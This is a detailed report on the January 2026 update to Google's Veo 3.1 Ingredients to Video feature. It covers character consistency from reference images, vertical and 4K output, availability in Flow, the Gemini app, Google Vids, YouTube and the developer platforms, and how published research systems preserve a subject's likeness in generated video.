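# Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video: the January 2026 update to reference images and character consistency

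## What is Ingredients to Video, and what could it do before January 2026?

Ingredients to Video is a feature of Veo, Google DeepMind's video generation model. A user describes a scene in writing and adds up to three pictures of things that should appear in it, such as a person, a product or a room. Veo then generates a few seconds of video, with sound, in which those things appear together. Google publicly calls the pictures ingredients, while developers know them as reference images. The feature dates from May 2025 and has run on the Veo 3.1 model since October 2025. In January 2026, Google's *Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video* announced more expressive clips, better consistency, vertical video and upscaling to 4K. *Video generation in the Gemini API*, Google's 2026 guide for developers, now recommends the newer Gemini Omni Flash by default and Veo 3.1 for particular jobs, such as extending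 a scene or fixing its last frame.

The written description, called the prompt, sets out who is in the shot, what happens, how the camera moves and what the viewer hears. Veo 3.1 turns a prompt into a clip of four, six or eight seconds at 24 frames a second, according to Google Cloud's specification page, *Veo 3.1*. Clips made with reference images are always eight seconds long. A longer story therefore needs several clips, and it is hard to keep characters consistent from one to the next.

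A Veo prompt that asks for a small, fluffy Shih Tzu doesn't specify the coat's markings, the length of the ears or the shape of the muzzle. The model fills in those details anew for each clip, so a second clip shows a similar dog, not the same one. Developers can repeat a result by setting a seed, a number that fixes the random element in generation. But Google Cloud's *Use reference images to guide video generation* says the video will be the same only if nothing else in the request changes. A second scene needs a different prompt, so a seed is of little use for showing the same dog in both.

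In this report, identity consistency means how far a character stays recognisably the same, within a clip and from one clip to the next. Drift is unwanted change in a face, costume, object or setting as a video goes on or a new clip begins.

### Four ways of steering Veo

Besides a text prompt, a user can give Veo a first frame, a first and a last frame, an earlier clip to continue, or reference images. In 2025, Katie Nguyen of Google tried two of these inputs on the same character, a Shih Tzu named Remy. This report uses Remy to explain the other two as well.

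In August, Nguyen (2025), in *How to use Gemini Image for Veo character consistency*, called keeping a character the same across clips "a complicated problem" and worked around it by supplying the first frame of each clip. Nguyen gave one photograph of a dog, Remy, to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google image model nicknamed Nano Banana, and asked for three new stills: Remy balancing on a bicycle outside a Google office, typing at a desk in headphones, and eating ice cream in a cafeteria. Veo 3 then animated each still for eight seconds. In this method, called first-frame image-to-video, the still becomes the opening frame of the clip and the prompt describes what happens next. The likeness at the start is as good as the still. The still also sets the opening camera angle, pose and background, and Veo has to generate anything the still doesn't show, such as the far side of the dog.

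The user can also supply a last frame to set how the clip ends. If the first frame shows Remy on the bicycle and the last shows Remy at the desk, Veo would generate the video between them. The user controls how the dog looks in those two frames but not in between. In Flow, Google's AI filmmaking tool, this feature is called Frames to Video, and *Introducing Veo 3.1 and advanced capabilities in Flow* (Gallegos and Iljic, 2025) recommends it for transitions.

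Extension uses the final second of an existing clip to generate a continuation, and users can chain continuations into a video of a minute or more. If Remy is trotting towards the office door in that second, the next clip can take him through it with the same coat in the same light. If he has left the shot, the final second contains no dog for Veo to match. Gallegos and Iljic therefore present extension as most useful for longer establishing shots, the wide views that show where a scene takes place.

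Unlike a first frame, a reference image doesn't have to be a frame of the video. In *A spooky day in the life* (2025), a Halloween sequel, Nguyen gave Veo 3.1 two pictures for each clip. One showed Remy in costume against a plain white background, and the other showed an empty café, gym or lounge with beanbags. The prompt described the shot. In the café clip, the camera zooms in as the dog lifts a mug and takes a sip. For the gym, Nguyen asked for a dog that runs into the room and hops on a treadmill. A first frame would have worked badly for that shot, because it would naturally show an empty gym and give Veo no likeness of Remy to keep.

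Nguyen's two posts are demonstrations by a Google employee. They can't serve as a comparison of the methods, because the scenes, costumes and version of Veo all changed between them and Nguyen measured nothing. Much of Remy's consistency in both posts also came from the image model, which drew a new picture of him for every clip before Veo began. Veo was never given a single picture of the dog to use for all three scenes.

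### From Flow's launch to Veo 3.1

Google launched Flow on 20 May 2025, the same day as Veo 3, the first Veo model to generate sound. Hume, Carey and Iljic (2025) promised in *Meet Flow* that users could create a subject once and place it in different clips "with consistency". Flow was at first open only to subscribers in the United States, on plans costing $19.99 or $249.99 a month, according to TheWrap's *Google Unveils New AI Tool to Help Directors Create New Scenes*.

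Ingredients to Video originally ran on Veo 2, not the newer Veo 3. *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* (Collins, 2025) announced "reference powered video" as an addition to Veo 2, available in Flow that day. In June, Google's *Flow Help Centre* said that Veo 3 accepted a text prompt or a first frame, and that choosing Ingredients to Video switched the user back to Veo 2, which had no sound. Speech worked only from text prompts, so a creator who wanted a character to talk had to describe that character in words, the method that preserves a likeness worst. Google's Flow changelog lists making images talk with Veo 3 under 1 July, so speech became available with first frames that summer. Videos made from reference images had no sound until October.

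From early on, Flow users could supply up to three pictures of subjects, locations or objects, or one picture whose style the video should imitate. By late summer, businesses had a similar choice through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI models. An experimental version of Veo 2 there accepted up to three pictures of one person, character or product, or one style picture.

On 15 October 2025 Google released Veo 3.1 and moved the feature onto it. The clearest improvement was generated audio, which Gallegos and Iljic announced for Ingredients to Video, Frames to Video and Extend for the first time. They also claimed "stronger prompt adherence", meaning that clips follow instructions more closely, and better picture and sound when Veo works from images. They gave no figures for either claim, and they described the features that gained audio as experimental.

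Fortin, Cobo and Vernade (2025) announced in *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* that developers could supply up to three reference images of a character, object or scene, in a paid preview at the same price as Veo 3. Google's announcements conflicted on timing, because Gallegos and Iljic wrote in a footnote the same day that Ingredients to Video was still "coming to the Gemini API".

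Google Cloud's *使用参考图片直接生成 Veo 视频*, a later Chinese edition of the guide to reference images, limits style pictures on Vertex AI to the experimental Veo 2 and lists only pictures of subjects for Veo 3.1. Google's two October announcements were less precise, and both mention style among the things that reference images can control.

Google was already claiming consistent characters at this stage. Fortin and colleagues wrote that Veo 3.1's image-to-video functions improved quality while "maintaining character consistency across multiple scenes", and they recommended reference images for keeping a character the same from shot to shot. A month later, Google's *Use “Ingredients to Video” from Veo 3.1 to create clips from images* (2025) went further, inviting office users to make a story in several shots in which a character's face "remains identical" while expressions and camera angles change.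 This reads more like advertising than a description of what the October model did, because taken literally it left nothing for the January update to improve. None of these posts reports a test or a failure rate.

Outside opinion in the autumn was more reserved. The filmmaker Pete Tomkies, in Videomaker's *Google launches updated Veo 3.1 video generation model*, found the output stunning at times for animation and fantasy but still saw something uncanny in its realistic people. This complaint about realism is little evidence of how consistent the characters were, since a face can look slightly wrong in the same way in every clip.

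### Picture shape and resolution

After the October release, the Gemini API at first accepted reference images only for 16:9 video, the wide format usually used for televisions and computers, and not for 9:16, the upright format usually used for phones. Google's documentation did not make this clear.

The best evidence of the earlier limits is *Veo 3.1 Reference Images*, a thread on Google's developer forum. Duvnjak, whose code asked for vertical video, reported that Veo 3.1 rejected every request containing a reference image, even though the code followed the official example and text-only requests worked. Changing the resolution or length made no difference. Alisa Fortin, the Google product manager who co-wrote the October post for developers, replied that reference images supported only 16:9 "at the moment", that 9:16 would come "very soon", and that she would correct the table of settings.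 Another developer in the thread found that reference images also worked only in eight-second clips and only when the request contained no first or last frame.

Fortin's reply is also a reason to be cautious about older documentation. Google Cloud's specification for the experimental Veo 2, updated on 4 September 2025, lists both shapes and a resolution of 720p (720 lines of picture). Those entries apply to the model as a whole, so they do not establish that vertical video worked with reference images. The table that misled Duvnjak had the same problem.

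Flow's changelog lists vertical video in general on 10 September 2025 and vertical Ingredients to Video on 18 December, almost four weeks before Google announced vertical output as new in January. Google Vids, the company's video editor for offices, did not get vertical Ingredients to Video until 13 January, the date of Google's *Ingredients to Video in Veo 3.1 now supports portrait-sized clips* (2026).

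The October model could already generate video at resolutions above 720p. Nguyen's published code for the Halloween clips sets the resolution to 1080p, the usual standard for high-definition video, with two reference images attached. Flow had also offered free upscaling to 1080p since at least June 2025. Upscaling enlarges a finished video using a model that estimates the missing detail, so the video model itself doesn't have to generate at the higher resolution.

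### Where the feature is available

Google released Ingredients to Video across its products over several months, and users of different products got its functions at different times.

- Flow is the filmmaking tool in which the feature first appeared. Users can generate clips there, store their ingredients and arrange the results into scenes. They had made more than 500 million videos by late November 2025, according to Ahluwalia (2025), in *4 ways to refine your content in Flow*, though that total covers every way of making a video in Flow.
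- The Gemini app is Google's chat assistant. It gained the feature in November 2025, as Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in November's Gemini Drop* (2025) records. Li, in *Gemini app gets a new way to guide photo-to-video generations*, reported a limit of three images and access for paying subscribers.
- Google Vids belongs to Workspace, Google's suite of office software. Google announced the feature there on 18 November 2025, with product pictures, company logos and training videos as its examples.
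- The Gemini API lets developers call Veo from their own programs. Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API* is its current manual.
- Vertex AI does the same for businesses that use Google's cloud. Veo 3.1 left preview there on 17 November 2025. Google's 2026 documentation calls the platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.
- YouTube, Google's video-sharing service, is on the list of products that received the January 2026 update.

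## What did Google change on 13 January 2026?

Google announced that clips made from reference images would be livelier and more consistent, and that users could now generate them in vertical format and at up to 4K. Anyone with access can check the format and resolution by generating a clip. Liveliness and consistency are matters of degree, and Google gave no measurements of either, only examples it had chosen.

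### Livelier clips from short prompts

Google said that even short prompts now produce "dynamic and engaging videos" with "richer dialogue and storytelling". It did not define "richer dialogue", which could mean more lines, better lines or more natural voices. Fortin and colleagues had already credited Veo 3.1 with natural conversations and synchronised sound effects in October, so dialogue itself was not new.

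Google's posts about particular products are slightly clearer. Google told users of Google Vids to expect a "faster pace and engaging shots". On the Gemini app's X account, it promised "better outputs with less prompting", in a post reproduced by TestingCatalog, a site that follows AI releases. Both descriptions fit a system that fills in more of what the user leaves out. For example, someone might attach a picture of Remy, the Shih Tzu from Nguyen's demonstrations, and write only that the dog orders a coffee. The prompt doesn't specify what the barista answers, where the camera goes or what Remy does while he waits. To make a livelier clip, the system would invent more of these details.

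That would suit a casual user better than a director who wanted a quiet shot. It may also work against consistency, because a dog that turns round and jumps onto the counter reveals parts of his body that no reference image shows. Google made both promises in the same post and did not discuss a trade-off between them.

Google's post for developers, *Enhanced Veo 3.1 capabilities are now available in the Gemini API* (Fortin, 2026), covered only consistency, vertical video and resolution. It did not include the claim about livelier clips. Logan Kilpatrick of Google listed the same three items on X that day.

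Google described Veo and its videos as "expressive" and did not mention faces or emotions, but some news reports said the update made characters more expressive. Gülen (2026), in *Google upgrades Veo 3.1 with native vertical video generation*, wrote that it improves "character expressions and movements". Analytics Insight's *Google Veo 3.1 Update Brings Easy Vertical AI Video Creation* said that characters "express clearer emotions". A video can be expressive through its pace, camera work or music, so these reports go beyond what Google promised, and Gülen described no test that would support the claim. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind updates Veo 3.1 with reference image function* referred only to "dynamic and expressive videos" and attributed the claim to Google.

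### Characters, settings and blended ingredients

Google wrote that identity consistency is now "better than ever" and that characters keep looking the same "even as the setting changes". "Better than ever" compares the model with earlier versions and doesn't rule out failures. Fortin made a stronger promise to developers, that the model preserves identity and background details, "ensuring your characters and settings remain consistent across videos". Kilpatrick made the most modest claim, reporting only that consistency had improved. None of the three statements included a failure rate, so developers could not work out how many clips they would need to generate for each usable one.

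The collage at the top of the announcement shows unrelated subjects, including an astronaut on Mars, a raccoon working as a barista and a person in a hallway. Viewers can't tell from it whether any of them would look the same in a second scene. Google also published example clips, which are better evidence because viewers can watch a character move. But the clips don't show how many attempts Google discarded, or what the October version would have produced from the same prompt and pictures.

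Press reports added little evidence. Android Authority's *Google updates Veo so videos finally fit phone screens* (2026) said Google had promised "no jarring shifts in character appearance", which is firmer than anything in the announcement. No Film School's *Google Announces That Its Veo Generative AI Model Has Gotten an Expressive* said Veo was getting much better at identity consistency, but still called the problem "one of the most critical issues limiting larger adoption". It reported no test to support either claim.

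Google promised that settings and objects would stay stable within a scene and be reusable across scenes. If Remy drinks his coffee in a café, the counter and lamps should stay the same while the camera moves, and the same café should be available for a later clip. Users could already attach one picture of a café to two requests in October, so the January update could only have made the two cafés match more closely. Google did not say by how much. A picture of the setting takes one of the three places for reference images, which leaves two for characters and objects.

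Google also claimed that Veo can blend different kinds of ingredients, such as characters, objects, textures and stylised backgrounds, into one coherent clip. Its post on X, quoted by the Japanese technology site PC Watch, demonstrated this with a clip made from three photographs. A single clip shows that blending is possible, but not how often it works. Combining ingredients wasn't new either. *Google announces Veo 3.1 and updates Flow with more controls, tools* (Li, 2025) had described the October feature as taking images of several characters, objects and styles.

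Blending is also harder to judge than likeness. A tester can compare a generated face with the reference image, but there is no correct picture of a photographed dog in a watercolour café. The dog may look pasted in if he stays photographic, but he loses some of the detail that made him recognisable if Veo paints him to match the room. Google promised both faithful characters and seamless blends without saying which takes priority when they conflict.

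### Vertical video and 4K

Google presented 9:16 output as new to Ingredients to Video, although Flow had offered it since December. In October, Veo 3.1 could already make vertical clips from a text prompt or a first frame, as Li reported. Fortin said that generating a full vertical frame "delivers faster results" than cropping a wide one, but gave no timings.

PetaPixel's *Google Veo 3.1 Updates Promise Even More Realistic AI-Generated Video* (2026) explained that Veo 3.1 had stopped at 1080p and that users could now reach 4K through upscaling. Google also promised a "sharper, cleaner video" at 1080p but published no measure of sharpness. Google's staff used different terms for the 4K process. The announcement calls it upscaling, Kilpatrick called it upsampling, and Fortin wrote of "enhancement techniques" with which "the model now outputs" clearer video. Fortin's wording could suggest that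 Veo itself generates at 4K, but the other two accounts point to a separate step that enlarges the video.

According to a footnote, Google offered upscaling to 1080p and 4K only in Flow, the Gemini API and Vertex AI. People who made clips in the Gemini app, Google Vids or YouTube could get the other improvements but not 4K.

### October 2025 and January 2026 compared

Some coverage overstated what was new. PetaPixel wrote that the update "enables people to create videos from reference images", which Flow users had been doing since May 2025. The table below compares the feature at the release of Veo 3.1 in October with the feature after the January update. The October entries come mainly from Fortin and colleagues and from Gallegos and Iljic, and the January entries from Google's announcement and developer guide.

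| | October 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference images per clip | Up to three | Up to three |
| Sound | Generated audio, new to the feature and experimental | Generated audio, with a promise of richer dialogue |
| Picture shape with reference images | 16:9 | 16:9 or 9:16 |
| Resolution | 720p or 1080p | 720p, 1080p or 4K, depending on the product |
| Clip length with reference images | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
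| Flow | Available | Adds 4K; vertical since 18 December |
| Gemini app | Not yet; arrived in November | Adds vertical |
| Google Vids | Not yet; added late in 2025 | Adds vertical |
| Gemini API | Paid preview | Adds vertical and 4K |
| Vertex AI | Preview | Adds vertical and 4K to the preview models |
| YouTube Shorts and YouTube Create | Not available | Available for the first time |

The limits of three images and eight seconds did not move, so a one-minute story still needed at least eight clips.

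YouTube Shorts, the site's format for short vertical videos, and YouTube Create, its phone app for editing video, offered Ingredients to Video on Veo 3.1 for the first time. This widened the feature's audience more than any other change. The feature would have been of little use in Shorts without vertical output, which may explain why Google announced the two together.

Google said the enhanced feature was available in the Gemini app that day and "rolling out" to Flow, Google Vids and the two developer platforms, although Fortin told developers they could use it immediately. In Vids, Google opened it to most paid Workspace plans and to Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers. Some cheaper business plans, nonprofits and certain education plans got temporary access, which Google guaranteed until 31 May 2026. Workspace administrators had no setting to turn the feature off.

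### Did the model itself change?

Fortin credited the better consistency to "the updated model". Google's technical records for the same day don't identify a new one.

Developers choose a model by naming it in each request. The sample code that Fortin and colleagues published in October uses `veo-3.1-generate-preview`, and Google's guide still gave that name after the update. Google's Gemini API changelog has one line for 13 January, which covers 4K and "more support for portrait videos in all resolutions". Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* say that "Veo 3.1 Preview models" gained 9:16 video from reference images and upsampling for 1080p and 4K. Neither record mentions consistency, dialogue or livelier clips.

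Fortin's phrase could refer to several changes. Google may have trained Veo further, which would change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Or it may have left Veo alone and changed the software around it. For example, a language model could expand a short prompt into a detailed one before Veo receives it, which would make clips livelier. Other software could prepare the reference images differently. 4K output requires no new Veo weights, because an upscaler works on the finished video. Google may also have done both, and we can't tell which from its posts of 13 January.

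The unchanged name is weak evidence that the weights stayed the same. Google Cloud's release notes record three improvements between September and December 2025 to a virtual try-on model, which shows how clothes would look on a person, but the model kept the name `virtual-try-on-preview-08-04`. So Google does not always rename models when it improves them, at least while they are in preview.

In the try-on case, though, the release notes recorded each improvement in quality. The January notes mention no such improvement for Veo, which may mean that only the listed functions changed. But Kilpatrick announced better consistency on the same day. If that claim is true, the notes left out a real improvement, and they can't show whether it came from Veo's weights or from the processing around them.

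Google Cloud's specification still dates the release of the business version of Veo 3.1, `veo-3.1-generate-001`, to 17 November 2025, two months before the update. An earlier German edition of the page lists 720p and 1080p for this version and reserves 4K for the preview models, but the current edition lists 4K for the business version too. Google therefore added at least one function after November without changing the name or the date. Because 4K relies on upscaling, this doesn't establish that the model changed, but we can't conclude from the November date that everything stayed the same.

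All this makes a fair before-and-after test difficult. A tester would want to run the same prompts and reference images through both the October and January versions many times, because results vary from run to run. But both versions had the same name in the Gemini API, so developers had no separate name for requesting the October version after the update. Clips saved before 13 January still show what that version could do, but people mostly published their better results, and a tester can repeat those only if the creator also kept the prompt and images.

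Someone who had saved a complete request and its seed before the update could have sent the same request again afterward. If Google's seeds reproduce a clip exactly, a different result would show that something had changed, but not what had changed or whether the new clip was typical.

Vertex AI may briefly have allowed a better comparison. According to the release notes, only the preview models received the January functions, so a tester could have sent the same wide-format request to the preview and to the business version from November. The result would still have been uncertain, because Google did not specify which of them had received the consistency improvement. Google Cloud withdrew the preview on 2 April 2026 and directed users to the business version.

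Better reference images could also make Veo's consistency seem to have improved more than it had. In the January announcement, Google advised users to create their ingredients with Nano Banana Pro, an image model it had released in preview on 20 November. A creator who followed this advice would have changed both the reference images and the video system since October. If Remy then looked more like himself from clip to clip, some or all of the improvement might come from the image model, so a test of the January update would have to reuse the October images.

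## How can a video model keep a character's appearance from reference images?

Google has outlined how Veo generates video, but the documents it published with Veo 3 don't explain how the model uses reference images. The *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes a latent diffusion system, which starts with random noise in a compressed form of video and removes the noise step by step. The *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) lists images among the inputs but doesn't explain how the model uses them. In the January post for developers, Fortin wrote only that the model "intelligently synthesizes your inputs".

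Veo 3.1 probably shares the basic design of Veo 3. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote in its card for Veo 3.1 Lite, another model in the family, that Lite is based on Veo 3, and referred readers to the Veo 3 card for the architecture. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company revised the Veo 3 card on 13 January 2026, superseding the May 2025 edition.

Researchers outside Google have published much more than Google has about generating video from reference images of one or more subjects, which they call subject-to-video generation. Their systems show how a model can keep a subject's likeness and why it sometimes fails. We can only infer whether their explanations apply to Veo unless Google documents its own method.

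### From noise to video

An eight-second clip at 24 frames a second and 720p has 192 frames and about 177 million pixels. Veo works on a compressed version of them. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and rebuild it, turns the video into a much smaller grid of numbers called latents, and another autoencoder does the same for sound. Veo then removes noise from both sets of latents together, which should help a bark occur when Remy the Shih Tzu opens his mouth.

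Google says that it trains a network to remove noise from latents but gives no equations. Many published systems use a method called rectified flow. One of them is Phantom, a system from ByteDance that Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom*, describe in detail. During training, the system mixes the latents of a real video, x₀, with random noise, ε:

x = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

Here t runs from 0 (clean video) to 1 (only noise). The network receives the mixture and predicts ε − x₀, the direction from the clean video to the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

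Suppose one number in the latents is 0.2 in the real video, the noise is 1.0 and t is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.6, and the correct prediction is 0.8. To generate a new clip, the system starts from pure noise and moves against the predicted direction in small steps. Phantom takes 50 steps, each with a length of 0.02 if they are equal, so the next value in the example is 0.6 − 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.584. The system updates every number in the latents at once at each step, and the autoencoder then turns the final result into pixels.

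The model uses the reference images through attention. In Veo, as in most recent systems, the network that removes the noise is a transformer. It divides the latents into tokens, each covering a small patch of the picture over a short time. Each token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The network compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and updates the token with the weighted average of the values. If tokens from a photograph of Remy are included, a token that will become his left ear in the fifth second can take in information from the ear in the photograph. *Vera* (2026), a paper on generating videos of people, describes this as a path from video queries to reference keys and values.

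The network uses attention in many layers and at every step, so the references can influence the whole clip. But a new clip starts from new noise and usually has a new prompt, and only the reference images stay the same. Anything about Remy that the images don't show, or that the network fails to take from them, can differ in the next clip, which is one cause of drift.

### Three ways to supply a likeness

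Early systems needed new training for each character. *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation by Frequency Decomposition* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main methods. DreamBooth, first used for images, fine-tunes the whole network on one subject, with a training objective that also preserves the network's earlier abilities. LoRA trains only a small set of parameters. Textual Inversion leaves the network unchanged and learns a new "word", a list of numbers that represents the subject.

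All of these methods need a training run for each new character before they can generate a picture or clip of it. Kling, a Chinese video service, offered a version for faces that required several videos of the same person and, according to Liu and colleagues, significant computing. Veo accepts new pictures with every request, so Ingredients to Video probably doesn't train on each character.

ConsisID, the system that Yuan and colleagues built, avoids the extra training by extracting a description of the face. A face-recognition network supplies features that stay much the same when the expression or pose changes. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, supplies more general ones. ConsisID merges the two sets and passes them to the transformer through cross-attention, in which the queries come from the video and the keys and values come from the face:

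new video tokens = old video tokens + attention(video queries, face keys, face values)

The system also places the reference face and a drawing of its key points beside the noisy latents at the start. This gives the network the face's broad shape and proportions, while cross-attention provides the finer detail.

A face-recognition network doesn't help with places such as a café, and it wasn't built for animals such as a Shih Tzu. CLIP features can represent both but lose detail. When Liu and colleagues gave Phantom only CLIP features, faces were smooth but less like the reference, and the model reproduced lettering and patterns poorly. One measure of subject similarity fell from 0.523 to 0.302.

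Phantom therefore relies mainly on a third method. It encodes each reference image with an autoencoder and attaches the resulting latents to those of the video, so that attention covers both. It also combines CLIP features from each image with the text prompt. To save computing time, Phantom calculates attention within small windows of the video and inserts the references into every window. It accepts one to four images, though Liu and colleagues warn that results may become unstable as subjects are added.

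*VACE* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a system from Alibaba, arranges the same ingredients as a timeline, with the reference images first, followed by one blank frame for each frame of the future clip. A second sequence, called a mask, marks the references with zeros, for "keep", and the blank frames with ones, for "generate". Two reference images and a clip of 192 frames would make a sequence of 194. VACE encodes the reference images separately so that they don't blur into the video, and removes them before turning the latents back into pixels. An image supplied as the first frame would instead take one of the clip's 192 places, marked "keep".

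Placing references beside the video would explain much of what Ingredients to Video does. The method works for people, products and rooms, needs no separate training for each one and doesn't determine the opening shot. Other designs could produce the same behaviour, so this remains a plausible guess about Veo. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes that newer model as a transformer with built-in support for text, image, video and sound inputs, which is consistent with this method but doesn't establish that the model uses it.

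The network also has to distinguish the clean reference images from the noisy video. *Aura* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system from the Chinese company Tencent, labels every reference token with a noise level of zero, whatever the noise level of the video. When the researchers gave reference and video tokens the same label, colours and identities visibly drifted.

### Weighting the pictures against the prompt

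A model trained this way may still follow the pictures or the prompt too loosely. Many systems correct this with classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network makes several predictions, some without part of the user's input. The differences between the predictions show what each input contributes, and the system can exaggerate those differences.

Phantom makes three predictions at each step. In simplified notation, its formula is:

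result = N + a · (I − N) + b · (B − I)

- N is the network's output with neither the pictures nor the prompt.
- I is the output with the pictures only.
- B is the output with both.
- a is the weight for the pictures, which Phantom sets to 3.
- b is the weight for the prompt, which Phantom sets to 7.5.

I − N is therefore the change from adding the pictures, and B − I is the further change from adding the prompt to them. If both weights are 1, the formula reduces to B, the ordinary output.

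For a small example, imagine that one number records how far Remy's head is turned, with 0 meaning that he faces the camera. Real latents have no such readable number. The photograph shows him from the front, and the prompt asks him to look round at the café door. Suppose that N is 0.40, I is 0.20 and B is 0.30, so the picture pulls the number down and the prompt pulls it back up. With Phantom's weights, the result is 0.40 + 3 × (−0.20) + 7.5 × 0.10, or 0.55. Other weights give very different results:

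| Weight for pictures (a) | Weight for prompt (b) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.10 |

Raising the weight for the pictures from 3 to 5 makes the dog face the camera again. The higher weight would also strengthen the markings on his coat, because the formula has no separate settings for identity and pose.

Large weights can also damage the picture. Zhou and colleagues use a similar formula in Aura, but apply the prompt first and measure what the references add to it. They found that simply adding the two changes at high weights produced oversaturation, colour drift and flicker. Aura therefore limits the size of each change before applying the weight, without altering its direction.

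*Harnessing Intrinsic Subject-Aware Attention for Controllable Multi-Subject Video Generation* (2026) goes further by giving each reference its own adjustable strength. Its method locates each subject within the video's latents and uses this to strengthen the likeness, without new training. A user could in principle keep Remy's appearance close to the reference and let the café vary.

### Why models copy the photograph

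In the most familiar failure, which researchers call "copy-paste", the subject keeps the pose, expression or lighting of the reference image even when the prompt asks for something else. Liu and colleagues show a girl whose expression stays fixed despite the prompt and a cartoon character whose movements remain as stiff as its reference. They also found that clips from Kling often opened with a frame almost identical to the reference image, as if the user had supplied it as the first frame.

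A video model may copy the pose and lighting of a reference image along with the character's appearance, largely because of its training data. The easiest way to build a training example is to take a video of a dog and cut the reference image out of one of its frames. The dog then has the same light on his coat, and often the same pose, in both the reference and the video the network has to reproduce, so copying everything reduces the training error. The network can't learn from such an example that it should keep the dog's markings but not the tilt of his head.

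Training on different pictures of the same subject largely removes this shortcut. If the reference shows Remy asleep indoors and the video shows him running on a beach, copying the pose or the lighting makes the prediction worse. Copying helps only with features the two share, such as his markings and the shape of his muzzle.

Such pairs are harder to collect. Liu and colleagues searched for the same subject in different videos, using a network that scores how alike two pictures are. They threw out pairs with very low scores, which probably showed different subjects, and pairs with very high scores, which were nearly copies. That left about a million pairs. Yuan and colleagues added slight noise to the reference images and, about half the time, took the face from outside the frames that the model had to reproduce.

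Zhou and colleagues instead used image-editing software to change the background and lighting of the references, as well as people's clothing and objects' poses. Face recognition and other similarity checks then removed edits that no longer resembled the original. This gave them about 15 million training examples without having to find each subject in a second video.

Both approaches can introduce errors. If the matching network pairs two different dogs that look similar, the model learns that an approximate likeness is good enough. Changing people's clothes could teach the model that clothing isn't part of a character, which would be a problem for anyone who wants a costume to stay the same.

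### Several subjects in one clip

With two or more subjects, the model must also track which features belong to whom. If a prompt mentions "a man" and "an elderly man", tokens for one can pick up features from the other's photograph. The clip may then show one man's face with the other's jacket, or a single person who resembles both.

Better prompts can prevent some of these mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' example, the model mixed up the subjects when the prompt asked for "a family of three" at a meal, but not when it identified each person by age and clothing. Matching the descriptions to the pictures in this way, both during training and in the prompt, raised the success rate from 65% to 95%. Phantom rewrites prompts automatically to do this. If Google does the same for Veo, it could improve consistency without changing the video model's weights.

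*MultiBinder* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the link between words and pictures into the model. The paper argues that subjects become mixed because most systems combine the prompt and the references without first establishing which phrase belongs to which image. MultiBinder first takes each phrase, such as "elderly man", and extracts the matching features from all the pictures. A second attention step compares those features with the phrase again and filters out any that don't fit. A language model that can also process images then identifies who does what in the scene, and its output guides the video model.

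The evidence for this explanation is fairly good, because Li, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of their system and measured the effect. A standard feature extractor, with no information about the phrases, raised their score for keeping identities separate from 51.6% to only 52.8%. Extraction guided by the phrases raised it to 56.3%, and the second attention step raised it to 59.5%. Those versions used half the training data. However, the researchers designed the score themselves, and their main commercial comparison was with Kling 1.6, an old model by late 2026. They found the same mixing between animals, such as a cat and a dog, and between objects, such as a teapot and a cup.

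Other systems separate the references by position. In a transformer, numbers called position embeddings encode where each token belongs in the picture and in time. The network can confuse two photographs more easily if they have neighbouring positions. Aura gives people, objects and scenes positions far apart from one another and adds a learned label for each category.

*MSR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) encodes each reference image separately and attaches a learned tag for its place in the list. It also shifts each image slightly in time, by −0.12, −0.08 and −0.04 seconds for three references at 25 frames a second. An earlier version joined the images into one continuous video, as if unrelated subjects were successive moments of a single scene. The new version confused clothing colours less often in the researchers' own trials, but they kept no counts and changed several things at once.

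Li, Chen and colleagues list the failures that remained. Two characters of the same sex in similarly shaped short jackets could still swap clothes, even when the jackets were different colours. A character in a grey jacket could change after turning round, or after the video cut away and back. The researchers conclude that a tag identifies the source of a feature but doesn't ensure that the feature ends up on the right character.

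Keeping a character's appearance consistent is harder when a video has cuts. *Rethinking Position Embedding as a Context Controller* (2026) deals with multi-shot videos, where a model can pick the wrong reference when two look alike. It also uses position embeddings to help the model find the right one. Two similar dogs in one story are therefore harder to keep distinct than a dog and a raccoon.

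### Sides that the reference doesn't show

A photograph of Remy's face doesn't show his tail, so the model has to invent one, and the next clip may have a different tail.

In *HarmoView*, another Tencent system, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in human faces. They distinguish two failures when a head turns far from the camera: the model either invents a profile unrelated to the person or forces features from the front view onto the side of the head, which distorts the face or makes it look generic.

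HarmoView attributes the forced match to how attention works. Attention weights always add up to one, so the network has to take information from somewhere, even when no token in the reference corresponds to the side of the head. HarmoView adds learned tokens in place of the missing views, and these can absorb the weight that would otherwise go to the wrong features.

The more direct solution is to supply more views. HarmoView can accept pictures of the same person from the front and the sides. Few collections pair such pictures with suitable videos, so Wang and colleagues filmed 1,000 people turning their heads, trained an image model on the footage, and used it to generate side views of people in existing videos. They checked that each of these estimated views still resembled the person, but had to relax the test as the head turned further because face recognition is less reliable from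 the side.

A single collage can also show a character from several angles. Li, Chen and colleagues used such collages, and MSR treats each one as a single reference.

### Likeness and movement

Zhou and colleagues report that when reference images influence a video strongly enough to preserve fine detail, they tend to produce rigid poses and copied backgrounds, while weaker influence lets the character's identity drift. A still image shows both a character's appearance and its pose at one moment, so a model that follows the image closely tends to reproduce both.

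Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they gave HarmoView several views of each face instead of only the front, the face-similarity score rose from 54.4 to 57.9, but the score for the amount of movement fell from 38.6 to 33.6. But face-recognition scores tend to be higher for faces that look towards the camera, so some of the higher similarity could come from people turning their heads less.

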